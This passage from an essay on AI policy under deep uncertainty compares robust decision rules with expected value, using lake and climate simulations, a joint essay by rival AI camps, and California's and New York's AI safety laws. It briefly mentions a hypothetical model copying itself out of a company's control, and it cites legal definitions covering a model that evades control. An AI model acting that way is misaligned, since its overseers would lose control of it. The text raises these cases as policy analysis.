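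Mogensen and Thorstad object that most of these rules give extreme credences too much power. They compare the range to a committee in which each credence has a vote. Under an older proposal by Martin Starr, each member votes for one favourite action, and the slowdown would win here with about 82% of the vote. But similar options can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of a committee prefers a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefers a tax alone. If someone offers two versions of the mix, its supporters divide and the tax wins. Robust satisficing avoids this by letting members approve every option they find good enough. With a threshold of 2, transparency is good enough across the whole range and the slowdown across 88% of it. With a threshold of 3, the slowdown is good enough across 81% of the range and transparency across none of it.

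But percentages of a range look a lot like probabilities. A person who treats every credence from 5% to 30% as equally likely to be the right one has, in effect, a single credence of 17.5%. The comparison then uses that credence instead of the range, and gives the slowdown an expected value of about 7.9, against 2.5 for transparency.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to the charge that the rule covertly assigns probabilities. Perhaps the evidence is too thin to support any single credence, and the range itself is the correct response to it. Measuring shares of the range would then not mean assigning probabilities to rival candidates for the truth. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are correct ones to be known. The reply also fails for the more common version of the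 rule, which counts worlds instead of credences, because exactly one of the worlds will turn out to be real. The charge looks right for that version.

### Whether AI risk probabilities can guide policy

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk probabilities have no sound basis. They go through the historical records people have proposed using, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much in estimating whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts nobody has seen because they have observed thousands of small ones and physics links an impact's size to its frequency, but AI has no comparable physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that counting deaths from AI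 so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for superforecasters, people with training and strong records in forecasting, was 0.38%, and three quarters of them put it at 1% or below.

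Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is very little help in judging their forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better, and with another, about a trillion. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to join the field, and because some scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for missing a rare event than for exaggerating its chance.

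These points greatly weaken the case for any particular number, but a rough credence can still settle a decision. On the values in the table, people who put superintelligence soon at 0.01% and at 1% should both reject the slowdown. If the slowdown were worth 6,000 in the superintelligence world instead of 60, it would win at any credence above about 0.1%, and the two groups should choose differently. The objection is therefore strongest against people who rest their case on a small chance of an enormous loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, and forecasting can't settle whether they should.

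However, giving up on probabilities is a poor defence against Pascal's wager. The usual reason not to base policy on the most frightening scenario anyone can describe is that it has a low credence, and neither minimax regret nor maximin takes credences into account. The largest regret in the table can therefore determine the choice under minimax regret, and the worst total outcome can determine it under maximin, however unlikely those scenarios are.

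Narayanan and Kapoor's point that policies have uncertain effects leads to a similar result. A slowdown could plausibly backfire by driving development into secret projects. If there is a 30% chance that it does as much harm in the superintelligence world as it was meant to do good, its expected value drops from 9.5 to 2.3, just below transparency. If the chance is 10%, its expected value is 7.1, still well ahead. The rules that don't use probabilities can't distinguish these cases. Minimax regret and maximin over totals both switch to transparency once the list includes a world where the slowdown is worth −60 and existing policy has the same outcome as in the superintelligence world, however unlikely the backfire is.

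Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader who accepted much of the 2024 essay objected that the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies should be helpful in that case too. The slowdown doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition, because its value in the normal world is −8. Wide release, which they cautiously recommend in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, doesn't meet the reader's condition. The reader also wondered how anyone who finds the forecasts so unreliable could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

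### The freedom to reject a forecast

Apart from questions of accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify the estimates behind the restriction, while those who oppose it don't carry the same burden. They base this on the liberal principle that the state should not restrict people because of beliefs they can reasonably reject. A company that loses the right to release a model can't ignore the forecast behind the ban the way a bettor can ignore a tipster's odds on a horse race, so the government owes it a better explanation than that a forecaster thought so.

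The principle distinguishes between policies that might have the same expected value. Licences for AI developers restrict what people may do, while public money for defences against AI misuse doesn't restrict them in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps explain the fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, this second group mostly felt that the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

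This seems the strongest part of their case, because it would still hold if forecasting improved a good deal. But it supports something narrower than a preference for robust measures. A very expensive programme of defences passes the test even if it helps only in the superintelligence world, while a minor licence that imposes very little burden could fail. The argument also gives a reason to accept a loss of expected value, but doesn't show that there is no loss. If the principle rules out the slowdown, a person with 20% credence in superintelligence gives up 7 units on the table's numbers. They may think that loss is worth accepting to live under a government that has to justify itself.

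People worried about superintelligence can also use the principle against AI companies. If a company builds a system that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and they never agreed to bear the risk. The principle protects the company only if developing AI counts as exercising a freedom and endangering others doesn't count as infringing theirs. Almost every safety law restricts somebody because of a belief that somebody disputes, so what the principle allows depends heavily on which disagreements are reasonable. With expert estimates running from 0.25% to 12%, it is hard to call either end unreasonable.

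A government might use a robust rule for practical reasons while accepting that expected value is the right standard in principle. Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, defends robust decision making as a procedure that helps institutions choose well, not as a theory of what makes a choice right. In his example, London needs a flood wall on the Thames that will last until 2100, but no climate model can reliably predict how high the water will rise. Planners can test different wall heights against many futures, revise the options and show the public what they did. Institutions are better able than individuals to deliberate this way, and they have a greater need to explain themselves.

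On that reading, the method is justified only if it produces good decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that anyone can yet show that it does over the long run, because the tools are only a few decades old and the policies they were built for will take much longer to have their full effects.

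## What simulation studies say robustness costs

Analysts can use computer models to test choices such as flood walls and climate policies decades before the real results are known. Some of these tests help estimate how much expected value people give up for robustness. In two of the most useful cases, a polluted lake and the world's climate, guarding against bad surprises led to stricter policies than trusting the best estimate did.

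### Thousands of futures instead of one forecast

Policy analysis traditionally starts from a forecast and looks for the policy that suits it best. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, explains how robust decision making reverses the order:

1. People propose a policy, say what they want from it and list what they are unsure about.
2. A computer runs the policy through a model thousands or even millions of times, with different assumptions each time.
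3. Analysts mark the runs in which the policy fails and use statistics to find the few conditions that most failures share.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a rule for changing course, and test it again.
5. They chart what each version gains and gives up, and leave the choice to the people responsible.

A 2016 transport plan for the Sacramento region of California set goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gases by 2035. Researchers simulated the plan under many possible futures to find which conditions determined whether it met those goals. The important ones included the fuel efficiency of cars and how much more people drive when the economy grows. Planners could then watch for those conditions and prepare responses without first agreeing on how likely they were.

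### A lake with a hidden threshold

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared decision rules for an imaginary town that wants to build beside a clear lake. Development adds phosphorus, and above some unknown concentration the lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently. The town could maximise expected utility, follow the precautionary principle, or choose a policy that is robust in one of three senses. A robust policy could give up some of the best performance to depend less on assumptions, do well enough across a wide range of futures, or keep options open.

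A university course exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), sets out the model and reruns part of it. Each year,

next phosphorus level = 0.2 × current level + natural inflow + town's pollution (+ 0.25 if the lake is past its threshold)

The natural inflow averages 0.1, and the extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows, and loses 10 for every year the lake is cloudy.

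If the threshold is 0.9, the lake can absorb about 0.62 units of pollution a year, ignoring random variation. If the threshold is 0.3, the limit is 0.14 units a year, and crossing the threshold is effectively permanent because a cloudy lake would settle at about 0.44, above the threshold, even with no further pollution.

The town's scientists think the threshold is probably near 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Strategy A is the best plan for a town that trusts them completely, and starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year. Strategy G starts with 0.01 and keeps a much wider safety margin. The rerun gave these average values over 100 years, with later years discounted:

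| True threshold | Strategy A | Strategy G | Regret from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

The course instructor couldn't fully reproduce the 2007 results and had to read Strategy G's settings off a chart, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the model shows why the imbalance occurs. A town on a fragile lake that follows Strategy A learns that its estimate was too high, and cuts pollution sharply, only after the lake has turned cloudy.

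If the scientists are right, the robust choice, Strategy G, gives up more than half of what the town could have gained. That is a lot to give up, and it looks small only when compared with a possible loss of 293.

The first version of robustness combines the two regrets:

score = z × regret if the best estimate is right + (1 − z) × regret in the worst case

Here z is the town's confidence in the best estimate, and a lower score is better. On the rerun's figures, Strategy A scores better only if the odds that the scientists are right exceed about 37 to 1, a probability of about 97%. With only two possible thresholds, this score ranks the strategies exactly as expected value would at a credence of z, so a town that is 90% confident gives up no expected value by choosing Strategy G. That choice appears to lose 8 only if one treats the scientists' estimate as certain.

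The second version, a form of robust satisficing, gives a similar answer. If a regret of up to 12 is acceptable, Strategy A fails when the threshold is below 0.6, while Strategy G passes at every threshold tested. Lempert and Collins found that all three versions picked similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. A town that can choose only between A and G must accept either a large risk or very little development. The original study had seven strategies, which allowed more gradual compromises.

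### What it costs to protect the worst 1%

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. They used a version of DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy, and added the possibility that warming shuts down a major system of North Atlantic currents.

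They varied four things: how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, how quickly the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much damage a shutdown does, and whether the currents are vulnerable at all. Eleven values for each of the first three and two for the last gave 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 futures, which they treated as equally likely. They then looked for the best path of emissions cuts under three criteria. W is total discounted wellbeing, E[W] is its average over all the futures, and E[W₀.₀₁] is its average over the worst 1%:

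- Expected utility: maximise E[W].
- Limited degree of confidence: maximise β × E[W] + (1 − β) × E[W₀.₀₁], where β is confidence in the probabilities.
- Safety first: maximise E[W] while keeping E[W₀.₀₁] above a chosen minimum.

Under expected utility, the best policy cut emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. With no confidence in the probabilities (β = 0), the best policy cut emissions by more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100, and eliminated them around 2135. An intermediate version produced cuts between these two.

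McInerney and colleagues measured wellbeing on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome without any emissions cuts and 100 is the best. They compared policies ranging from those that purely maximize expected utility to those that place no confidence in the probability estimates. Expected wellbeing stayed between 86 and 89 across all of them, while the average for the worst 1% of outcomes varied much more, between 45 and 65. Most of the loss in expected wellbeing came near the cautious end, where small further improvements in the worst cases required relatively large reductions in expected wellbeing. A government could therefore get much of the protection with little loss of expected wellbeing by stopping before that point.

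A loss of up to 3 points in 100 can be large in dollar terms, because the scale covers the whole discounted future of the world economy. The paper also estimates the value of learning in 2075 whether the currents are vulnerable. For the intermediate policy, this was worth about 20% of world output in 2005, or roughly $12 trillion, which equaled less than 3 points on the wellbeing scale. Losing the full 3 points would therefore cost at least $12 trillion.

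Someone also has to decide how much extra weight the robust policies should give to the worst cases. At β = 0.8, the worst 1% of futures count for about 21% of the total weight. People who believe the model's probabilities would see this as a large distortion, while people who suspect the probabilities are too optimistic might find it reasonable. McInerney and colleagues don't say which criterion a government should use.

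The robust choice here was a strict policy partly because of which uncertainties the study modelled. The worst futures were mainly those in which the planet warms far more than expected, and faster emissions cuts help in all of them. The four uncertain factors did not include the chance that cutting emissions would be ruinously expensive or would itself cause a disaster. If they had, strict policy might have done the damage in some of the worst 1% of futures, and the cautious choice could have been milder. The study also left out technologies such as carbon capture, which might have changed the results.

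More recently, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, also found that a climate policy meant to work well even if the models are wrong should cut emissions faster.

### Two methods applied to the same futures

The answer depends on how one defines robustness, so it matters whether different methods give the same advice. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared robust decision making with the info-gap method, which starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a policy's results become unacceptable. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

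This is fairly weak reassurance. The study used the same climate model and the same 2,662 futures as McInerney and colleagues, and McInerney and both coauthors took part. It compared only four emissions strategies. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich criticized a draft of the study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). He objected that info-gap examines only futures near the best estimate, which makes little sense if the estimate may be badly wrong. With four strategies and 2,662 futures, the researchers could simply have checked all 10,648 results. He also couldn't verify the findings, because the draft didn't include the formula or data behind them.

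His first objection matters for AI. Someone whose best estimate is that AI will be a normal technology could find that a policy works even if that estimate is fairly far off, but never test the policy against the arrival of superintelligence. Robust decision making avoids this mistake as long as the analysts include superintelligence among the futures they test.

### Finding a policy that nobody had proposed

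In the simulation studies, unlike under the veto rule, a policy can be chosen even if it does worse in some futures, as long as its gains in others are large enough. For example, Strategy G does worse than Strategy A when the lake is sturdy, and strict emissions cuts do worse than moderate ones if the climate turns out to be insensitive to carbon dioxide.

The veto rule would give a very different result for the lake. A town that allows no new pollution gets a value of roughly zero whatever the threshold, while strategies A and G both have negative average values if the threshold is 0.3. If "doing nothing" means no development, the rule forbids both strategies and leaves the town with the strictest option, which is to allow no new pollution.

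Researchers can also use these studies to redesign a policy after it fails. In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) used a more elaborate lake model and three worldviews, which social scientists call hierarchist, egalitarian and individualist. They worked out good policies separately for each worldview, then judged each policy by the standards of the other two. After finding where the worldviews conflicted, they tried a new type of rule that egalitarians would find more acceptable. It keeps regulation constant until development becomes clean enough, and only then relaxes it. Finally, they searched for versions of the rule that worked well under several worldviews.

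This simulation is the closest to the disagreement over AI, but Lempert explains that it measures regret as the distance between a policy's results and the nearest of the best results under another worldview, counting several goals at once. Converting that distance into the expected value lost by choosing a robust policy would require deciding how much clean water is worth compared with jobs, which is part of what the groups disagree about.

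Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, describes a similar process with real people in a small Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers interviewed 43 people and found three broad views of the problem. Some people blamed overdevelopment of the mountain and favoured parks and hiking trails. Others blamed heavier rain and wanted concrete barriers. A third group stressed limited money and was willing to relocate a few homes. Each group designed its own plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a combined set of measures. Linnerooth-Bayer argues that such compromises last because nobody has to give up their beliefs. She says that people who change their minds during a discussion typically change them back once they return to their own communities.

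A combined policy could help with AI in the same way. In the earlier three-world example, a government could pass the transparency rule now and commit to joining the verified slowdown if an agreed warning sign appears in companies' reports. Suppose the two policies' values can be added, and the sign appears 10% of the time in the normal world, 50% in the gradual world and 80% in the superintelligence world. Suppose also that waiting for the sign cuts the slowdown's value in the superintelligence world from 60 to 30.

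| Policy | Normal | Gradual | Superintelligence | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency only | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Transparency, slowdown if the sign appears | 1.2 | 5.5 | 27 | 7.65 |
| Transparency and immediate slowdown | −6 | 8 | 63 | 12 |

The expected values again use credences of 50%, 30% and 20%. The conditional policy passes the veto rule because its average value is positive in every world. It also recovers a little over half of the expected value that transparency alone gives up. It would still pass if the false alarm rate in the normal world rose to as much as 25%.

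But the sign has to appear in time. If it came too late for a slowdown to help in the superintelligence world, the conditional policy would be worth 2.85, barely more than transparency alone. Strategy A has the same weakness in a fragile lake, where the town gets clear evidence only after the damage is irreversible. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly therefore have good reason to distrust policies that wait for a warning.

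### AI policy without a model

Nobody appears to have published a robust decision making simulation of AI policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the approach but doesn't run one. The paper is about leading AI companies' safety policies, which specify the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

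The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and an organisation that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

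The registry seems useful under both of the main AI worldviews, because cyberattacks and rogue models would both require organisations to coordinate. Mengesha explains that companies might resist because each would bear the cost of preparing, while the benefits would spread across society. But the paper doesn't quantify those costs, or the registry's benefits compared with those of stronger measures. It says that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but doesn't make such a calculation. It therefore provides no evidence about how much expected value a robust AI policy gives up.

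A model that tested this for AI policy would be much harder to defend than the lake model. Phosphorus can be measured, and everyone in the imaginary town accepts that more of it makes a cloudy lake more likely. The two camps in AI disagree about whether restricting development makes the world safer or more dangerous. A programmer would have to pick one of those assumptions, or include both and decide how many simulated futures use each, and that choice would determine much of the result. The camps would also need a common way to compare lost freedom, slower economic growth and a risk of extinction.

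Climate models have such problems too. In *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) show 20 estimated probability distributions for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, which differ particularly in the chance of extreme warming. Economists also dispute how much weight to give future generations. When one team added the uncertainty from a full range of climate models to studies of economic damage, some of the studies' ranges became up to five times as wide. Still, almost all the estimates of warming from doubled carbon dioxide are at least 1°C, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

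A more defensible way to start on AI would be to build a separate model for each worldview, as Lempert and Turner did. Narayanan and Kapoor's model could include the harm from concentrating AI in a few companies, while Kokotajlo's could include AI that speeds up its own development. Running the same policies through both could show, for example, whether a conditional slowdown keeps enough of its value in Kokotajlo's model after the changes needed to make it acceptable in Narayanan and Kapoor's, though it wouldn't show which model was right.

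## What rival camps have agreed to support, and how strong it is

Without a model of AI policy, the best evidence on the selection claim is what people in rival camps have agreed to. If requiring everyone's acceptance favors weak measures, a list that both camps sign should be mostly weak. The best-known list contains several weak measures, but also a few that would be very demanding if a government enforced them as written. So far, American legislatures have mostly enacted the undemanding ones.

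### The joint essay

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop whose participants tried to find strong disagreements about AI's near future. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor both attended and were surprised when the attempt failed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was also there, brought the two groups of authors together and drafted a joint essay. The groups rewrote it until everyone thought it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November.

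The essay supports alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It also supports keeping current AI from controlling critical systems, requiring transparency and audits, building technical expertise in government, and spreading AI through the economy. It calls for governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI without outsiders knowing. The essay doesn't estimate what any of this would cost or achieve, so the table gives a rough judgement based on what each camp has written.

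| Action | Cost to developers | Benefit if AI is normal | Benefit if superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Modest | Some, as one safeguard among several | Very large |
| No AI control of critical systems | High if it covers the companies' own operations | Large, because current systems are unreliable | Large, until systems can get around the restriction |
| Published safety measures, whistleblower protection | Low | Moderate | Moderate, mainly as a warning |
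| Independent audits during and after training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Large |
| Expertise in government | Very low | Moderate | Large, if there is time to use it |
| Spread of AI through the economy | None, since it brings in customers | Large | Small or mixed |
| No secret intelligence explosion | Low, unless AI starts improving itself quickly | Small | Very large |

Publishing safety measures, training officials and selling more AI would barely inconvenience a developer, so they fit the selection claim well. Alignment research fits it less well. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider it extremely important for "strong AGI", the essay's term for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, because they expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but expect other controls to provide much of the safety. Both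 camps can therefore support a research budget, though they would probably disagree about its size.

Some of the other items are much more demanding than they sound. The essay lists data centres, nuclear weapons, government decisions and tech companies among the things AI must not control, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own jobs. Fully carrying out such a plan would mean letting AI run a tech company, so a strict version of the rule would block a central part of the industry's strategy.

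The audits are also demanding. The authors want independent auditors to evaluate the safety of systems regularly during training as well as at the end, which is much harder than only checking whether a company followed its own procedures. On self-improvement, they want the public to get information quickly about capability trends, alignment techniques and safety incidents. That would be a small burden on a company if AI research stayed slow, but a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have to reveal how far ahead it was.

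However, the essay contains no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, which makes it easier for both camps to sign. A reader who wants strict rules and a reader who wants light ones can each imagine their own version of "independent auditors". In a footnote, the *AI 2027* camp adds that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once people have rigorously shown that those systems are safe. That camp therefore supports the rule about critical systems for current AI, but not necessarily for later systems.

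The list omits each camp's most distinctive policies. It doesn't mention licences for developers or an internationally verified slowdown, which some people who fear superintelligence want. It doesn't recommend open model releases or competing regulators either, although Narayanan and Kapoor favour both. We would expect these omissions if each camp could veto policies. The selection claim therefore seems right about which policies a joint list excludes, but it is only partly right about how strong the remaining ones are. People willing to write an essay with their opponents also probably reach agreement more easily than most, so the two wider camps may agree on less.

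### A shared forecast that has aged badly

The rival camps could agree on policy partly because they agreed about the next few years. They all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. They expected most people to still have jobs, and AI to be unable to "independently discover new science". The *AI 2027* authors accepted this "only barely".

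Recent results in mathematics have already put the forecast about science in serious doubt. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

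If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early. The forecast may have referred only to discoveries about the physical or social world. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new scientific knowledge will probably require experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and that the social cost of these experiments limits how fast AI can learn. A proof needs no experiments, so their reason for expecting slow progress still holds. But the joint essay made no exception for mathematics, and the people who wrote it were all willing to call the forecast probable after looking hard for disagreements.

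The case for the agreed policies doesn't depend on this forecast. The policies were meant to make sense on any timeline, and faster progress doesn't make a transparency rule harmful. But the pace of progress affects how long the agreement is likely to last. Both camps accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, which let them treat the next few years alike and postpone their main dispute. If strong AGI arrives sooner than expected, they will have to face that dispute sooner.

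They would probably argue first about the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who expects to lose control of AI within two or three years has little reason to want more businesses to depend on it. That person would also want audits and checks on secret self-improvement much more urgently. Faster progress therefore most weakens the case for the items that burden developers least and strengthens the case for the demanding ones, at least for people who see the mathematical results as a sign of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor needn't see them that way, since their view always allowed for impressive capabilities with slow effects.

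### Policies with "no regret"

Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed a longer list before the joint essay. It sorts policies for resilience into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond. This includes research on AI risks, transparency requirements, expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
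- Specific defences that help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, reporting of harmful incidents, and incentives for software developers to defend their products with AI.
- Bets on AI being normal, such as open models, competing regulators and wide access to AI for defence.

They call the first three groups "no regret" and hope that experts with very different beliefs about AI can agree on them. Many of these policies overlap with those in the joint essay. Most of the cost would fall on governments rather than AI companies, so judging the list only by its cost to developers would make it look weaker than it is. A serious effort to defend hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks could be very expensive.

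The label also covers only the regret that comes from a wrong forecast about AI. A policy for equitable labour markets might be worthwhile under every forecast, but political parties disagreed about labour markets long before AI existed. People who agree completely about AI can still disagree about minimum wages or public money for newspapers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also recommends policies meant to hold up across a range of futures, but its list is somewhat tougher. It drew on workshops that more than 300 people attended. Its proposals include government testing, better model security, incident reporting, and delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that give attackers an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a delay can give defenders time to prepare, but a lasting restriction would be the nonproliferation they oppose.

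The report describes three views of AI: the normal view, the superintelligence view and a "mirage" view, whose holders think AI is overhyped and worry about fraud, wasted investment and distracted officials. It then examines global risks largely through the first two. A firm believer in the mirage view might think several of the recommendations waste attention on imaginary dangers, so requiring that camp's agreement could shorten the list considerably. The 300 participants can't be counted as supporters either, because the report says its views are not necessarily theirs.

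### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced AI chips show that groups can disagree about how burdensome a measure is. The United States limits which chips companies may sell to China, partly to slow Chinese AI development. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call this a "modest intervention", because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. Their judgement is fairly generous, since they had earlier listed export controls as an example of nonproliferation, an approach they oppose.

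They also think the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, since models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept that estimate and still strongly favor the controls, because a lead of a few months might decide who builds it first. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, can understand why a government that treats AI as normal would let the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

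Nvidia has an obvious reason to care. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

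By November the politics had changed. The Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese AI developers through overseas data centres, and the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues link the push for tighter controls to a scandal at Nvidia, and no new AI forecast seems to have caused the change.

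A government can easily announce an export restriction, but the restriction can shut a company out of a large market and complicate relations with China. A veto rule based only on worldviews about AI leaves out these interests. In practice, people with no firm view on superintelligence may have more power over the policy than either camp.

### Dean Ball and California's two bills

California's legislators tried to enact a demanding AI safety law before they settled for a milder one. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire independent auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state working group then published a report that emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the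 Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener wrote the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

The text of the act, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it;
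- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish them for speaking to the authorities.

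A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evading control. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

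These are real duties, but they leave the main safety decisions to the companies. The act sets no limit on acceptable risk. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can set a low standard and meet it, as long as the framework covers the required topics. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

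The reports on internal use go further, because officials could learn from them about dangerous systems that a company has never released. This is useful to anyone worried about secret self-improvement. But the act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, whereas the joint essay called for making similar information public.

SB 53 also provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster, intended partly to widen access to computing power. This resembles the package deal in which people who dislike a restriction get something they value in return. But the planning begins only if the legislature funds it.

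Even this act had opponents. An analysis for the California Assembly listed civil society groups, labour groups, AI safety organisations and the AI company Anthropic among its supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

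Ball, who expects superintelligence but distrusts early regulation, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 a year later. Wiblin attributes the change to how impressed Ball was by "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. Ball's objections to early regulation also help explain why he preferred SB 53. He worries that legislators will target the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or give authority to an institution that AI companies end up controlling. Those mistakes do less harm when a law mainly gathers information.

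He is also concerned about open models. He came into the field partly to defend them, because he thinks they might keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, though he admits they could be a terrible idea. Once anyone can download and alter a model, its developer would find it hard to meet a strict duty to prevent harm, but much easier to meet a duty to publish a report.

SB 53 doesn't match Ball's preferences exactly. He expects thresholds based on computing power to become outdated and would rather regulate companies than models. The act uses a computing threshold to decide which models it covers, then adds a revenue test for the main duties. It also requires a state agency to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which might ease his concern about locking in early choices.

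Both the bill and the technology had changed by the time Ball gave his support, so his case can't show how much each change mattered. The weaker bill was probably easier for a sceptic to support, as the selection claim predicts. But if better models also helped persuade him, the set of measures everyone accepts can grow as evidence arrives.

### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a weaker version. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature's version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million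 for later ones, and the amendment cut both by 90%.

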